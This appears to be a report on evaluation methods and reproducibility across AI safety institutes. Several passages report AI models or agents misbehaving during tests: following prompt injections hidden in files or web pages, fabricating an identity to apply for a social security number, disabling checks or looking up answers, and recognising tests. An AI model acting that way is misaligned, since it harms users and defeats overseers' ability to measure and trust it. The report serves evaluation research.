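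The measured failure rate depended heavily on who marked the responses. On 400 Japanese prompts, the judge found 41 of one model's responses unacceptable, or about 10 per cent. The Japanese annotators marked the same text and rejected those 41 and another 40, which doubled the failure rate to about 20 per cent. With the other model, the judge caught only 11 of the 30 responses that people rejected. Across all the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway.

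The gap varied by language, so an institute cannot correct automated marks by adding a fixed amount. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages.

Human marking was not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another in several cases, and a reviewer sometimes changed a mark on a second reading. A French and an English annotator disagreed about whether similar responses on how to disable copyright protection gave enough detail to act on. The Japanese team also noted that annotators could see which model had produced a response and what the judge had decided, and recommended hiding both.

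Translation also caused problems. The English version of one prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. In another prompt, the translator turned "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate the word into Spanish because "Helo" is not English. Canadian annotators found that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Correct translation would not have fixed that prompt, because a request that is lawful in one member country may be unlawful in another.

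Weak language skills could also make a model look safe. The Telugu annotator marked many responses harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. They used Singapore's settings but slightly different hardware or software to run the models, to see whether that alone changed the results. This was the closest the exercise came to a test of reproducibility, but the published findings do not compare the repeat scores with Singapore's. Singapore also took most of its results from a single run, after a few checks for consistency across repeated runs.

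### Agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they act through tools, which the testers have to build. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which the United States did not take part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

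The tasks on fraud and leaks were of three kinds. Some were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Some were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools from English into eight languages.

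The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates, which look alarming beside those for chatbots, reflect lack of skill as well as danger. On some harmless tasks, an agent that could not get a tool to work received the same failing mark as one that leaked a password. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A standard would need to report the two kinds of failure separately, because a clumsy agent may become dangerous once its developer improves its skills. French testers wrote an alternative marking prompt that also recorded whether tool calls failed.

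The two judge models disagreed with human annotators far more often than the judge in the language exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators. Some disagreements came from the rules. When an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, annotators recorded a failure because it had already done part of the harm, while the judges sometimes recorded a pass.

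South Korea tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected safety. It ran one model at eleven settings from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference. If that held for other models, a common protocol could let each institute choose its own temperature and focus on choices that matter more. But the Korean team used the two judge models to score the results, and errors by those models could have hidden a small effect.

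The tools mattered more. A simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the site's normal search syntax, so agents that used that syntax correctly got errors. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Some agents noticed that their environment was artificial. One of them applied for a US social security number under a fake identity it had created, while warning the user to run such simulations responsibly.

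The cybersecurity strand had the best design for a standard-setter, because the British, European and Australian participants all ran the same two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, on the same two models. According to the AI Security Institute, they began with baseline runs to make sure their set-ups matched, and wanted to find out which variables affect the reliability of such tests. The report on the exercise has separate appendices on prompt variations and on bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers used in the tests.

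### Who ran the tests

According to Adan and colleagues, Singapore and Britain helped to lead all three exercises and ran models in each. They record no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya's staff marked and analysed Kiswahili responses in the second exercise, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking rules. Kiswahili was also one of the three languages in which the judge models were least reliable.

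The paper reaches only cautious conclusions from this, because reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of others, and Canada, a rich country, may have chosen to specialise in languages. A small institute can also draw on outside expertise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists among its contributors a university institute, two private companies and Data61, the data and digital research arm of the national science agency.

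Letting one institute run everything is practical because it saves money and removes differences between computers and settings, but a standard has to work despite those differences. An institute that has only marked responses from Singapore's platform cannot confirm that the method works on its own platform. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise, mainly so that it can evaluate independently. This would also produce much better evidence about the method.

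The American and British institutes tried another arrangement in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published joint reports, but each institute ran its own tests to complement the other's. This is a sensible way to cover several dangers in the short time before a release. It gives little evidence about reproducibility, because results from tests that measure different things can't be checked against each other.

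### A common protocol or the same result

The institutes have shown that they can run a common protocol. They agreed on tasks, translated them, used one marking guide across ten languages and published their mistakes. They also learned from one exercise to the next. For example, after the Japanese complaint that the judges' verdicts were visible, Singapore kept them off the main annotation sheet in the agent exercise.

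The evidence that the institutes get the same results is much weaker. The clearest case is GSM8K, where three scores ended up within 1.6 points of one another, but only after the teams had read one another's logs and corrected their settings. The institutes also described the test as probably saturated, and when a model gets nearly every question right, scores can't differ much. On the reading test, where each institute wrote its own prompts, the scores were more than nine points apart.

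Within weeks, the three teams identified exactly which choices had made their school mathematics results differ, so the discrepancy does not seem to show that the institutes are unready to write standards for anything dangerous. Their experience supports a limited standard that lists the choices an evaluator must fix or disclose, including the prompt, the token limit, the parser, the marker and the number of runs. It does not yet support a rule that attaches consequences to a particular score. If a regulator had set a limit of 15 per cent for unacceptable responses, the model in the Japanese test would have passed with the automated judge and failed with the human annotators.

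### What a repeat would have to show

The named models all date from 2024 and the unnamed ones are at least a year old, so their scores are almost no evidence of how safe current systems are. The lessons about testing methods remain more useful, but nobody knows whether institutes can agree in their assessments of a model that works for hours, uses real tools and may recognise that it is being tested.

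A repeat would need a current model that the developer does not change during the exercise, and every participating institute would need the same version with the same safeguards. This could be the hardest condition to meet for the strongest closed models, since few institutes receive them before release. Two or three institutes would be enough to start, provided at least one had no part in drafting the protocol. If that institute could reproduce the results from the written protocol alone, other laboratories probably could too.

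Each institute should run the test and submit its score before seeing the others' scores. The pilot's participants discussed registering their plans in advance, which would serve the same purpose. The institutes could still compare logs and correct errors afterwards, but they should publish both the first and the corrected scores, because the first scores show how well the protocol works for people who can't ask its writers for help.

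The institutes would also need to run each test more times. Suppose an agent had an even chance of passing each of 156 tasks. Two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5.7 percentage points about a third of the time, by chance alone. Averaging four runs at each institute would halve the typical gap. The institutes would have to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as disagreement. Measurement laboratories have established statistical tests for this.

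The tasks should be hard enough that the model fails a good share of them, and all the institutes should allow it the same time, tools and number of attempts. Before marking the main results, annotators from every institute could mark the same sample of responses without seeing each other's marks. If they disagreed widely, they would need to rewrite the marking rules before going on.

Even close agreement between institutes would not prove that the test was good. If the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, every institute could report the same falsely reassuring score. If the institutes repeat the exercise, they should include some tasks in a more realistic setting and check the transcripts for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

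## Guidance documents as early forms of standards

The institutes learned from the joint exercises which choices make test results differ, and the Network has since written down some of those lessons. Its members have issued three common texts: a statement on risk assessment in November 2024, a list of agreed points and open questions in February 2026, and a best practice document in July 2026. Each text covers a narrower subject in more detail than the one before.

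### From risk to measurement

The first text was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office coordinated it with Britain. The members wanted risk assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

The term "actionable" matters most for standards. The members suggested that assessors could estimate a risk and compare it with a predefined level of tolerance to determine which safety measures should follow. A safety standard works in much the same way. But the statement sets no tolerance level for any risk, and each member kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" assessments under its own frameworks. Two institutes could therefore both follow the statement and reach opposite conclusions about the same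 model.

In 2024 the members wanted any estimate of risk to take account of the harm that could follow once people used the system. Their next common text, fifteen months later in February 2026, put less emphasis on risk. It listed as an open question whether an evaluation needs a risk model at all, meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm. The two positions are compatible, since many evaluations measure something other than risk. But institutes that have not agreed when to use a risk model are far from agreeing on thresholds.

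Any experimental scientist would accept most of the eight points of agreement in the February list. According to UK AISI, evaluators should publish enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. They should also report each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. The advice to consider different languages and cultures is less obvious, but the Network's exercise in ten languages supports it. NIST called the points of agreement a "preliminary consensus".

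In July three institutes published answers to three of the five open questions, which UK AISI summarises. INESIA advises evaluators with little money to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to start with light tests. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but to withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends realistic test environments and "meaningful thresholds" for deciding whether a product is fit for use. Each answer is the view of a single institute, and no institute addressed risk models or report templates.

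### The best practice document, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a twenty-page guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for businesses and governments. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests.

After stating the purpose of a test, an evaluator should define the "measurement construct", the ability under test. Many abilities have several parts, and the evaluator should measure these separately or at least keep one from distorting the measurement of another. For example, a model that fails a chemistry question containing a long table may be bad at chemistry or just bad at reading tables.

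The evaluator then has to justify the choice of benchmark by reading some of the questions, checking that there are enough of them and that they vary, and explaining how they relate to the construct. The drafters also want evaluators to justify any use of automated marking, because software scores some abilities more easily than others and evaluators can drift into measuring whatever is easy to score.

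Next, the evaluator designs the protocol, which covers every procedure from choosing the questions to scoring. The evaluator should make results comparable, keep conditions as close to real use as practical, and balance thoroughness against cost.

The most concrete advice concerns capability elicitation. If an evaluator rewrites the prompts until a model does well on a set of questions and then reports its score on the same questions, that score will be too high. The drafters call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. They recommend three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score.

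This precaution makes the score less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, it leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. If a model gets half of 40 questions right, the standard error, a common measure of chance variation, is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points if all 200 are scored. The drafters describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and accept that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. With a small benchmark, the evaluator may have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

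Evaluators should also record the settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on and which company hosted it, since hosts may run the same model in different ways. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that solves a task one time in five scores about 20 per cent if the evaluator averages the attempts, but has an 89 per cent chance of passing if the evaluator accepts one success in ten attempts. Either method can be right, depending on whether the user of the result cares about reliability or about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

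During the test, evaluators log all of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model and code versions. They start with small runs and read transcripts to find errors. A model may have looked up the answers online or disabled a check that it was failing. It may also have remarked that it was being tested, which the evaluator should report.

Sometimes the host runs a model badly, which lowers the model's scores. To catch this, evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations and investigate large differences. This is sensible, but it could weaken their independence, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when the score falls below the developer's will tend to agree with the developer.

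### Same marking, different prompts

The document's rule on comparability is the closest the Network has come to settling a technical dispute. The same markers should always assess every model, using the same criteria and marking scheme, but prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. Evaluators should keep a prompt constant if they want to know which model responds best to it, and adapt it to each model if they want to know the most each can do, because wording that suits one model may make another look weak.

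This rule would have helped in the 2024 pilot. The low score Singapore recorded on school mathematics came partly from its parser, which is part of the marking, so the rule would have required the institutes to align it from the start. The gap on the reading test came from different prompts, which the rule would have allowed as long as each institute stated whether it was measuring best or ordinary performance.

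But two evaluators may both want a model's best performance, and one may spend a day improving the prompts and the other a month. The second will probably report a higher score, though both have followed the rule. The guidance gives no minimum effort or stopping point, so a developer that wanted a dangerous ability to look small could stop early. A standard for regulators would have to set a budget of time and computing power, or require evaluators to show that further effort no longer raised the score.

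### What the document leaves out

The drafters excluded several kinds of evaluation, as well as two tasks that come before and after a test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats the exclusions in its notice about the guidance.

| Left out | What the work would show |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Whether someone can get past a model's safeguards |
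| Agents | How a model behaves when it uses tools over a long task |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Propensity | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift | How much a model helps a person, compared with an internet search, for example |
| Open-world evaluations | How a model copes with open-ended tasks outside a fixed test |
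| Building new tests | How to measure an ability that existing tests do not cover |
| Interpreting results | What a score means for a decision |

These headings cover most of what worries governments about frontier models. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved agents. Evaluators need a human uplift study to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, and a propensity test to find out whether it tends to deceive its operators. Much of UK AISI's best-known work consists of getting past models' safeguards.

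The rest is mostly testing what a model knows or can work out from a written question. The drafters suggest that such tests can screen models before more expensive work. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a dangerous subject, a full uplift study is probably unnecessary. The screen becomes less useful as models improve, because the strongest ones can answer the questions.

The drafters reasonably chose to begin with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and they say that the Network may cover the other areas later. For a regulator, the most serious omission is how to interpret results, because a regulator that adopted the Network's testing procedure would still have to decide alone which score should stop a release.

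### Compared with a formal standard

The drafters wrote almost entirely in "should", the word the IAEA uses in its guides. They use "must" for evaluators only once, saying that those who aim to measure typical performance must make sure that what they observe reflects how the model would perform in practice.

The document also does not explain how an outsider could check whether an evaluator had followed it. Many of its instructions are to "consider" something, which no auditor can verify. Others would be easy to check, such as keeping the three sets of questions separate, retaining full logs and recording the model version. A standards committee could turn these into requirements with little rewriting.

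The document advises evaluators to number the versions of their code, but it has no version number or review date itself. It does not name its drafters or describe any public consultation. People from industry and civil society attended the meeting in Seoul, but attendance is a poor substitute for the chance to comment on a published draft.

The Network has been more open about uncertainty than about dissent. The document leaves some questions unresolved, including whether running a version of a test with less computing power counts as good practice. The February list records that participants could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, but not who took which side. IAEA staff, by contrast, record how they dealt with every comment on a draft.

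### The American draft behind it

Much of the document comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that the American centre released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document covers the first two parts in the same order and leaves out most of the third. It takes its three principles for designing a protocol from the draft and refers readers to it about ten times.

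Other members supplied some of the detail. The advice on dividing the questions into three sets comes from UK AISI, and several passages on scoring refer to Singapore's guidance. But the structure comes from the US centre, which had a lot of influence despite its small budget because it had a thorough draft ready when the others needed one.

NIST also opened the American draft to public comment until 31 March, a step the Network's document seems to have lacked. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, but some respondents published their own. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), written on behalf of civil rights and civil society groups, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)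 presented a group of researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

The Network cites the initial draft that NIST released for comment. If NIST changes the draft substantially in response, the Network's references will point to superseded advice, and the members have announced no procedure for updating them.

NIST has also gone further than the Network's document on statistics, which the document treats briefly. In February it published NIST AI 800-3, on generalised linear mixed models, a method that can separate differences between AI models from differences in question difficulty. NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to ExecutiveGov, this precision depends on the evaluator specifying the statistical model correctly. A standard could require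 a margin of error now and leave evaluators to choose the method, so that small organisations without a statistician could still comply.

### Other national guidance

The institutes and their governments have also written their own guidance, some of it on subjects the Network has not covered. In July 2024 and January 2025, the American institute issued drafts of NIST AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and red teaming. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation wrote a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The Network's document draws on the kit for a point about business aims, which is that an employer screening job applicants with software must decide whether missing a good candidate is worse than letting a weak one through.

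After the incidents of summer 2026, British and American officials turned their attention to how developers act. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A group within NIST's industry consortium gave feedback on the text.

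The same month, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. It also noted that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

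Neither text came from the Network. National institutes can publish faster on their own, which matters after an incident. But a developer that works in both countries may end up with two sets of advice on the same problem, and international guidance ought to prevent that.

### Software as a standard

A harness is a software package that sends questions to an AI model, collects the answers and scores them. An evaluator who runs a test in a popular harness accepts dozens of technical choices without reading any guidance. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that the results of nominally identical evaluations often differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that conflicting scores for a single model on a well-known benchmark came from different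 harnesses.

The Network's document recommends using an established harness, such as UK AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. Both include many public benchmarks and record logs consistently. A common harness reduces coding errors and makes it easier for others to repeat the work. If most evaluators used Inspect, its default settings would standardise more of their practice than a twenty-page document could.

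Researchers outside government use Inspect too. *Pander Score* (2026), a study of how readily models defer to a user's opinions, used it to reach every model tested, and Inspect translated the study's settings into the form that each company's system required. But evaluators who agree on a harness still cannot make companies offer the same controls. Several reasoning models in the study did not offer the setting that makes output as consistent as possible, so the scores may vary if someone repeats the test.

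Inspect is not yet the standard for the whole field, which uses more than two dozen harnesses, but it is closer to being one among the institutes. If it became dominant, UK AISI could change how thousands of tests work by releasing an update, without asking the other members. A mistake in the software could also produce the same wrong result in every laboratory, and the matching results would look like confirmation. The Network could reduce both risks by giving several members a say over major changes and by checking important results in a second harness.

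Another solution is to let the software differ but standardise how results are recorded. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has proposed a common format and started a shared collection of results, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). A common format does less than a common harness to make scores agree, but it makes it easier to find out why they differ.

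### Is the science ready?

Many specialists doubt that evaluation is mature enough for standards. In 2024 the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, described the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found no agreement even on the meaning of "evaluation". Some people meant tests of the model itself, while others included studies of the model's effects on users and society. In 2026 the Network still had to explain in a footnote that it used the word for a single set of tests, which others call a benchmark.

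Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *AI Evaluation Digest* reports an analysis of 60 benchmarks that found half of them saturated, most often the older and smaller ones. Keeping the questions secret did not reliably prevent saturation, although it may still stop models from being trained on the answers. A standard that named particular benchmarks could oblige evaluators to keep running tests that were no longer informative. The Network avoided this problem by describing how to choose a benchmark rather than requiring a particular one.

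A more serious difficulty is that models may notice when someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that this awareness has already undermined the validity of some evaluation procedures, and that nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested misses some cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network's document treats how to measure this unspoken awareness as an open research question.

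But waiting has drawbacks, because governments are already making decisions. Finlay compares the situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that companies would save money if countries used the same evaluations, even if only some made them compulsory.

Policymakers may also give evaluations more authority than is justified. Abdu and Jacobs, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, argue that policy documents invoke evaluations as if they were standards, and so the product of consensus, deliberation and expertise. If so, postponing real standards will not keep weak tests out of policy, and may let them in without the scrutiny of a standard-setting process.

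*AI Evaluation Digest* describes Evals-consensus, an initiative launched in early 2026 to find out what experts agree on. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in successive rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The organisers set out their procedure in advance and invited people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes the preparation for a study of this kind. Reviewers searched more than fifty publications for statements recommending or warning against something in evaluation, and sorted them into practices for experts to judge. They described the result as "not a finalized standard".

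Unlike the Network's list of agreed points, a Delphi study can show how strongly each group supports a practice and, for example, whether developers reject something that independent evaluators want. But experts can agree on a method that does not work, so laboratories would still need to try a widely supported practice on the same model and compare results.

The IAEA prefers to wait for maturity before setting standards, which is a good reason to keep thresholds, agent tests and propensity tests as guidance for now. It is a much weaker reason to delay a standard for records and reports, since evaluators already know how to keep logs, record settings and give a margin of error. These requirements would still be useful even if every current benchmark became obsolete, because readers could see why an old result no longer applied.

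Such a standard should also cover the evaluators themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. The Network's document covers methods thoroughly but has no provision for disclosing who paid the evaluators. A standard could require this disclosure without further research.

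## How metrology and accreditation bodies recognise each other's results

A ministry that receives a test report from a foreign institute has to decide whether to rely on it or pay for its own test. Shared guidance helps only a little, because the ministry still can't tell how well the foreign institute followed it. Importers and regulators have long had the same problem with measurements of voltage, weight or pesticide residues, and two international systems now deal with it. In one, national measurement laboratories compare their results and publish the differences. In the other, the accreditation bodies that check whether ordinary laboratories are competent also check one another.

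### National measurement laboratories

Metrology is the science of measurement. A national metrology institute, such as NIST in the United States or the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, keeps its country's most accurate measurement standards. In October 1999 the directors of national metrology institutes began signing a mutual recognition arrangement written by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which works under a treaty called the Metre Convention. According to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), from the bureau that coordinates the system (BIPM), institutes from 38 states and two international organisations signed at the start. By January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes.

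The system depends on key comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, often an object such as an electrical resistor that travels from one to the next. Each laboratory reports a value and an uncertainty. A committee of specialists works out a reference value, and the bureau publishes each laboratory's difference from it, along with the uncertainty of that difference. The arrangement's text, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003), calls this pair of numbers the "degree of equivalence". It shows how well a laboratory agrees with the others but does not establish which result is correct.

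An institute that wants others to accept its certificates must also have a quality system and declare how accurately it can make each kind of measurement. Other institutes review these claims and may visit to examine its procedures. The approved claims go into a public database, which NIST designed. If a comparison reveals a significant deviation that the institute cannot resolve, the penalty is mild but visible to every customer. The database records the deviation, and the institute must either withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty.

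Not every metrology institute has to take part in every comparison. The most experienced laboratories normally join the worldwide comparisons, and some also join regional ones, which link the remaining institutes to the reference value. The Network could use a similar design, since only a few of its members receive the strongest models.

Directors sign the arrangement with their governments' approval, but it is not a treaty. It creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law, and it does not commit regulators in a signatory's country. The CIPM expected it to provide the technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation.

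The CIPM MRA also started with a good deal of evidence, because national metrology institutes relied provisionally on results going back to about 1988 while the first full round of comparisons was under way. *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), by the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, reported almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries on measurement capabilities. By comparison, the network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises.

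### Accreditation bodies

Most tests take place in commercial, hospital and university laboratories, and there are too many of them to compare directly. An accreditation body instead sends assessors to check whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The assessors use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

In 2000 the members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) formed an arrangement to recognise one another's work. These accreditation bodies evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011, and each accepts reports from laboratories the others have accredited. ILAC's *Facts & Figures* counts more than 114,600 accredited laboratories in 2024. In October 2025 the arrangement had 121 signatories from 122 economies, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* (2025).

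On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced both ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members accredited the bodies that certify management systems, products and people (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). It runs a single recognition arrangement, and existing accreditations remain valid. Singapore's accreditation body is a full member (SAC, 2026), and Australia's is a founding member (NATA, *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*, 2026). At least two Network members therefore already have a national body whose accreditation of an AI laboratory other countries could recognise.

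The two systems support each other. A food laboratory's scales are only as accurate as the weights used to calibrate them, and the accuracy of those weights ultimately depends on a national metrology institute. According to the CIPM's text, the validity of accreditation agreements likewise depends on the accuracy of national measurement standards. AI evaluators have no comparable reference standard for calibrating their tests.

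### How laboratories score agreement

Metrologists often summarise a comparison with the En score, which relates the difference between two results to their combined uncertainty:

En = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, so the true value should lie within that distance of the result about 95 per cent of the time. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories, treats an absolute value below 1 as acceptable.

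Suppose two institutes test the same model, each with its own random sample of 200 questions, and report scores of 62 and 71 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). Doubling it gives expanded uncertainties of 6.9 and 6.4 percentage points, which combine to 9.4 points. Dividing the 9-point difference between the scores by 9.4 gives an En of 0.96, so the institutes pass.

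If each institute had used 1,000 questions and its score had stayed the same, the uncertainties would shrink to 3.1 and 2.9 points. En would then be 2.1, a clear fail, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the nine-point gap.

A pass may therefore mean only that the test was too small to reveal a disagreement. Two reports that pass can also lead to different decisions. If a regulator restricted any model that scored above 65 per cent, the two reports based on 200 questions would agree statistically, but only one would lead to a restriction.

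An institute could pass a measurement comparison more easily by claiming a larger uncertainty. The metrology system discourages this by publishing the uncertainty each institute claims, so customers can compare competing institutes.

### When the institutes use the same questions

The formula assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. They are not if both institutes use the same questions, because an unusually hard set will lower both scores. The errors are then positively correlated, and part of the uncertainty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller's formula for this case, which he uses to compare two models, subtracts a term for the correlation:

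U(difference) = √(U₁² + U₂² − 2rU₁U₂)

If the institutes use the same 200 questions and the correlation r is 0.5, the uncertainty of the difference falls from 9.4 to 6.7 points. This raises En to 1.35, so the institutes fail.

At this correlation, the model would get about 110 questions right at both institutes and 44 wrong at both. These 154 questions give no evidence of a difference between the institutes. Of the other 46, the model would get 32 right only at the second institute and 14 right only at the first. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that the institutes ran or marked the test differently.

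Questions within a test can also be related. A test of 100 questions, each asked in ten languages, provides much less independent information than 1,000 unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this almost doubled the standard error on one mathematics benchmark with translated questions, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The Network has run tests in up to ten languages, so its institutes would have to make this correction before calculating an En score.

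### Uncertainty that more questions do not remove

The usual standard error of a score accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt or of the AI model that marks the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates these other sources of error and finds that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications, one on safety and one on ideology. Adding questions narrows the stated margin of error without reducing the error from these other sources, so the score may still depend on an arbitrary choice of marker.

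If the usual standard error in the example were 60 per cent too small, the true uncertainty would be 2.5 times as large, and the institutes with 1,000 questions each would pass after all.

| Design | Uncertainty of the 9-point gap | En | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate questions each | 9.4 points | 0.96 | Pass |
| 1,000 separate questions each | 4.2 points | 2.1 | Fail |
| The same 200 questions, correlation 0.5 | 6.7 points | 1.35 | Fail |
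| 1,000 separate questions each, uncertainty 2.5 times as large | 10.5 points | 0.86 | Pass |

Institutes would have to agree on what their uncertainties include before they could interpret an En score. To test whether the written protocol is precise enough to produce the same result everywhere, they should leave out the variation caused by choices the protocol was meant to settle. A failing score would then mean that the protocol needs work. They should include that variation if they want to know whether a ministry can treat two reports as compatible.

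The choice of marker is likely to matter most in safety tests. When Messing had three AI models mark the same 141 responses, the choice of model accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the marking prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three markers and three prompts cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an AI marker agreed with itself on repeated trials 86 per cent of the time, but different markers agreed with one another only 76 per cent of the time.

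NIST and the Canadian institute have already proposed guidelines that would have evaluators report confidence intervals, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The paper warns against calculating these intervals from an AI marker's raw scores, particularly when the sample is small. It recommends first comparing the AI's marks with human marks, and not using the AI marker if the two sets are only weakly related.

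### An error that lasted fourteen years

Comparisons between good laboratories can miss mistakes. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (Giblin, Fletcher and Porter, 2025) describes one at NPL, Britain's metrology institute. From 2001 to 2015, NPL's calibrations of certain high-value resistors were wrong by about 0.7 parts per million because software used a voltmeter's readings incorrectly. NPL claimed an uncertainty of only 0.4 parts per million for one type of resistor.

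In 2006 NPL and 20 other participants took part in a comparison that included the other affected type. The difference between NPL's result and the reference value had an uncertainty of about 4 parts per million, so an error of 0.7 parts per million would have changed an En score by less than 0.2. Nobody noticed the error until 2015, when NPL and its German counterpart both measured a new, more stable instrument and got different results.

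NPL had kept its raw data, so it could recalculate the old results. It notified every customer who had received a wrong certificate, and their replies suggested the error had done little harm. Giblin and colleagues recommend that national institutes keep their uncertainty at least ten times smaller than their customers need, so that an undiscovered mistake like this does not matter much.

AI institutes could easily copy the record-keeping, but the safety margin would be very hard to copy. If a regulator needed a score to be accurate to within 5 percentage points, an institute with a tenfold margin would have to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5 points. For a model that gets about half the questions right, that would take 40,000 independent questions, even before allowing for differences between markers.

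### What changes when the object is an AI model

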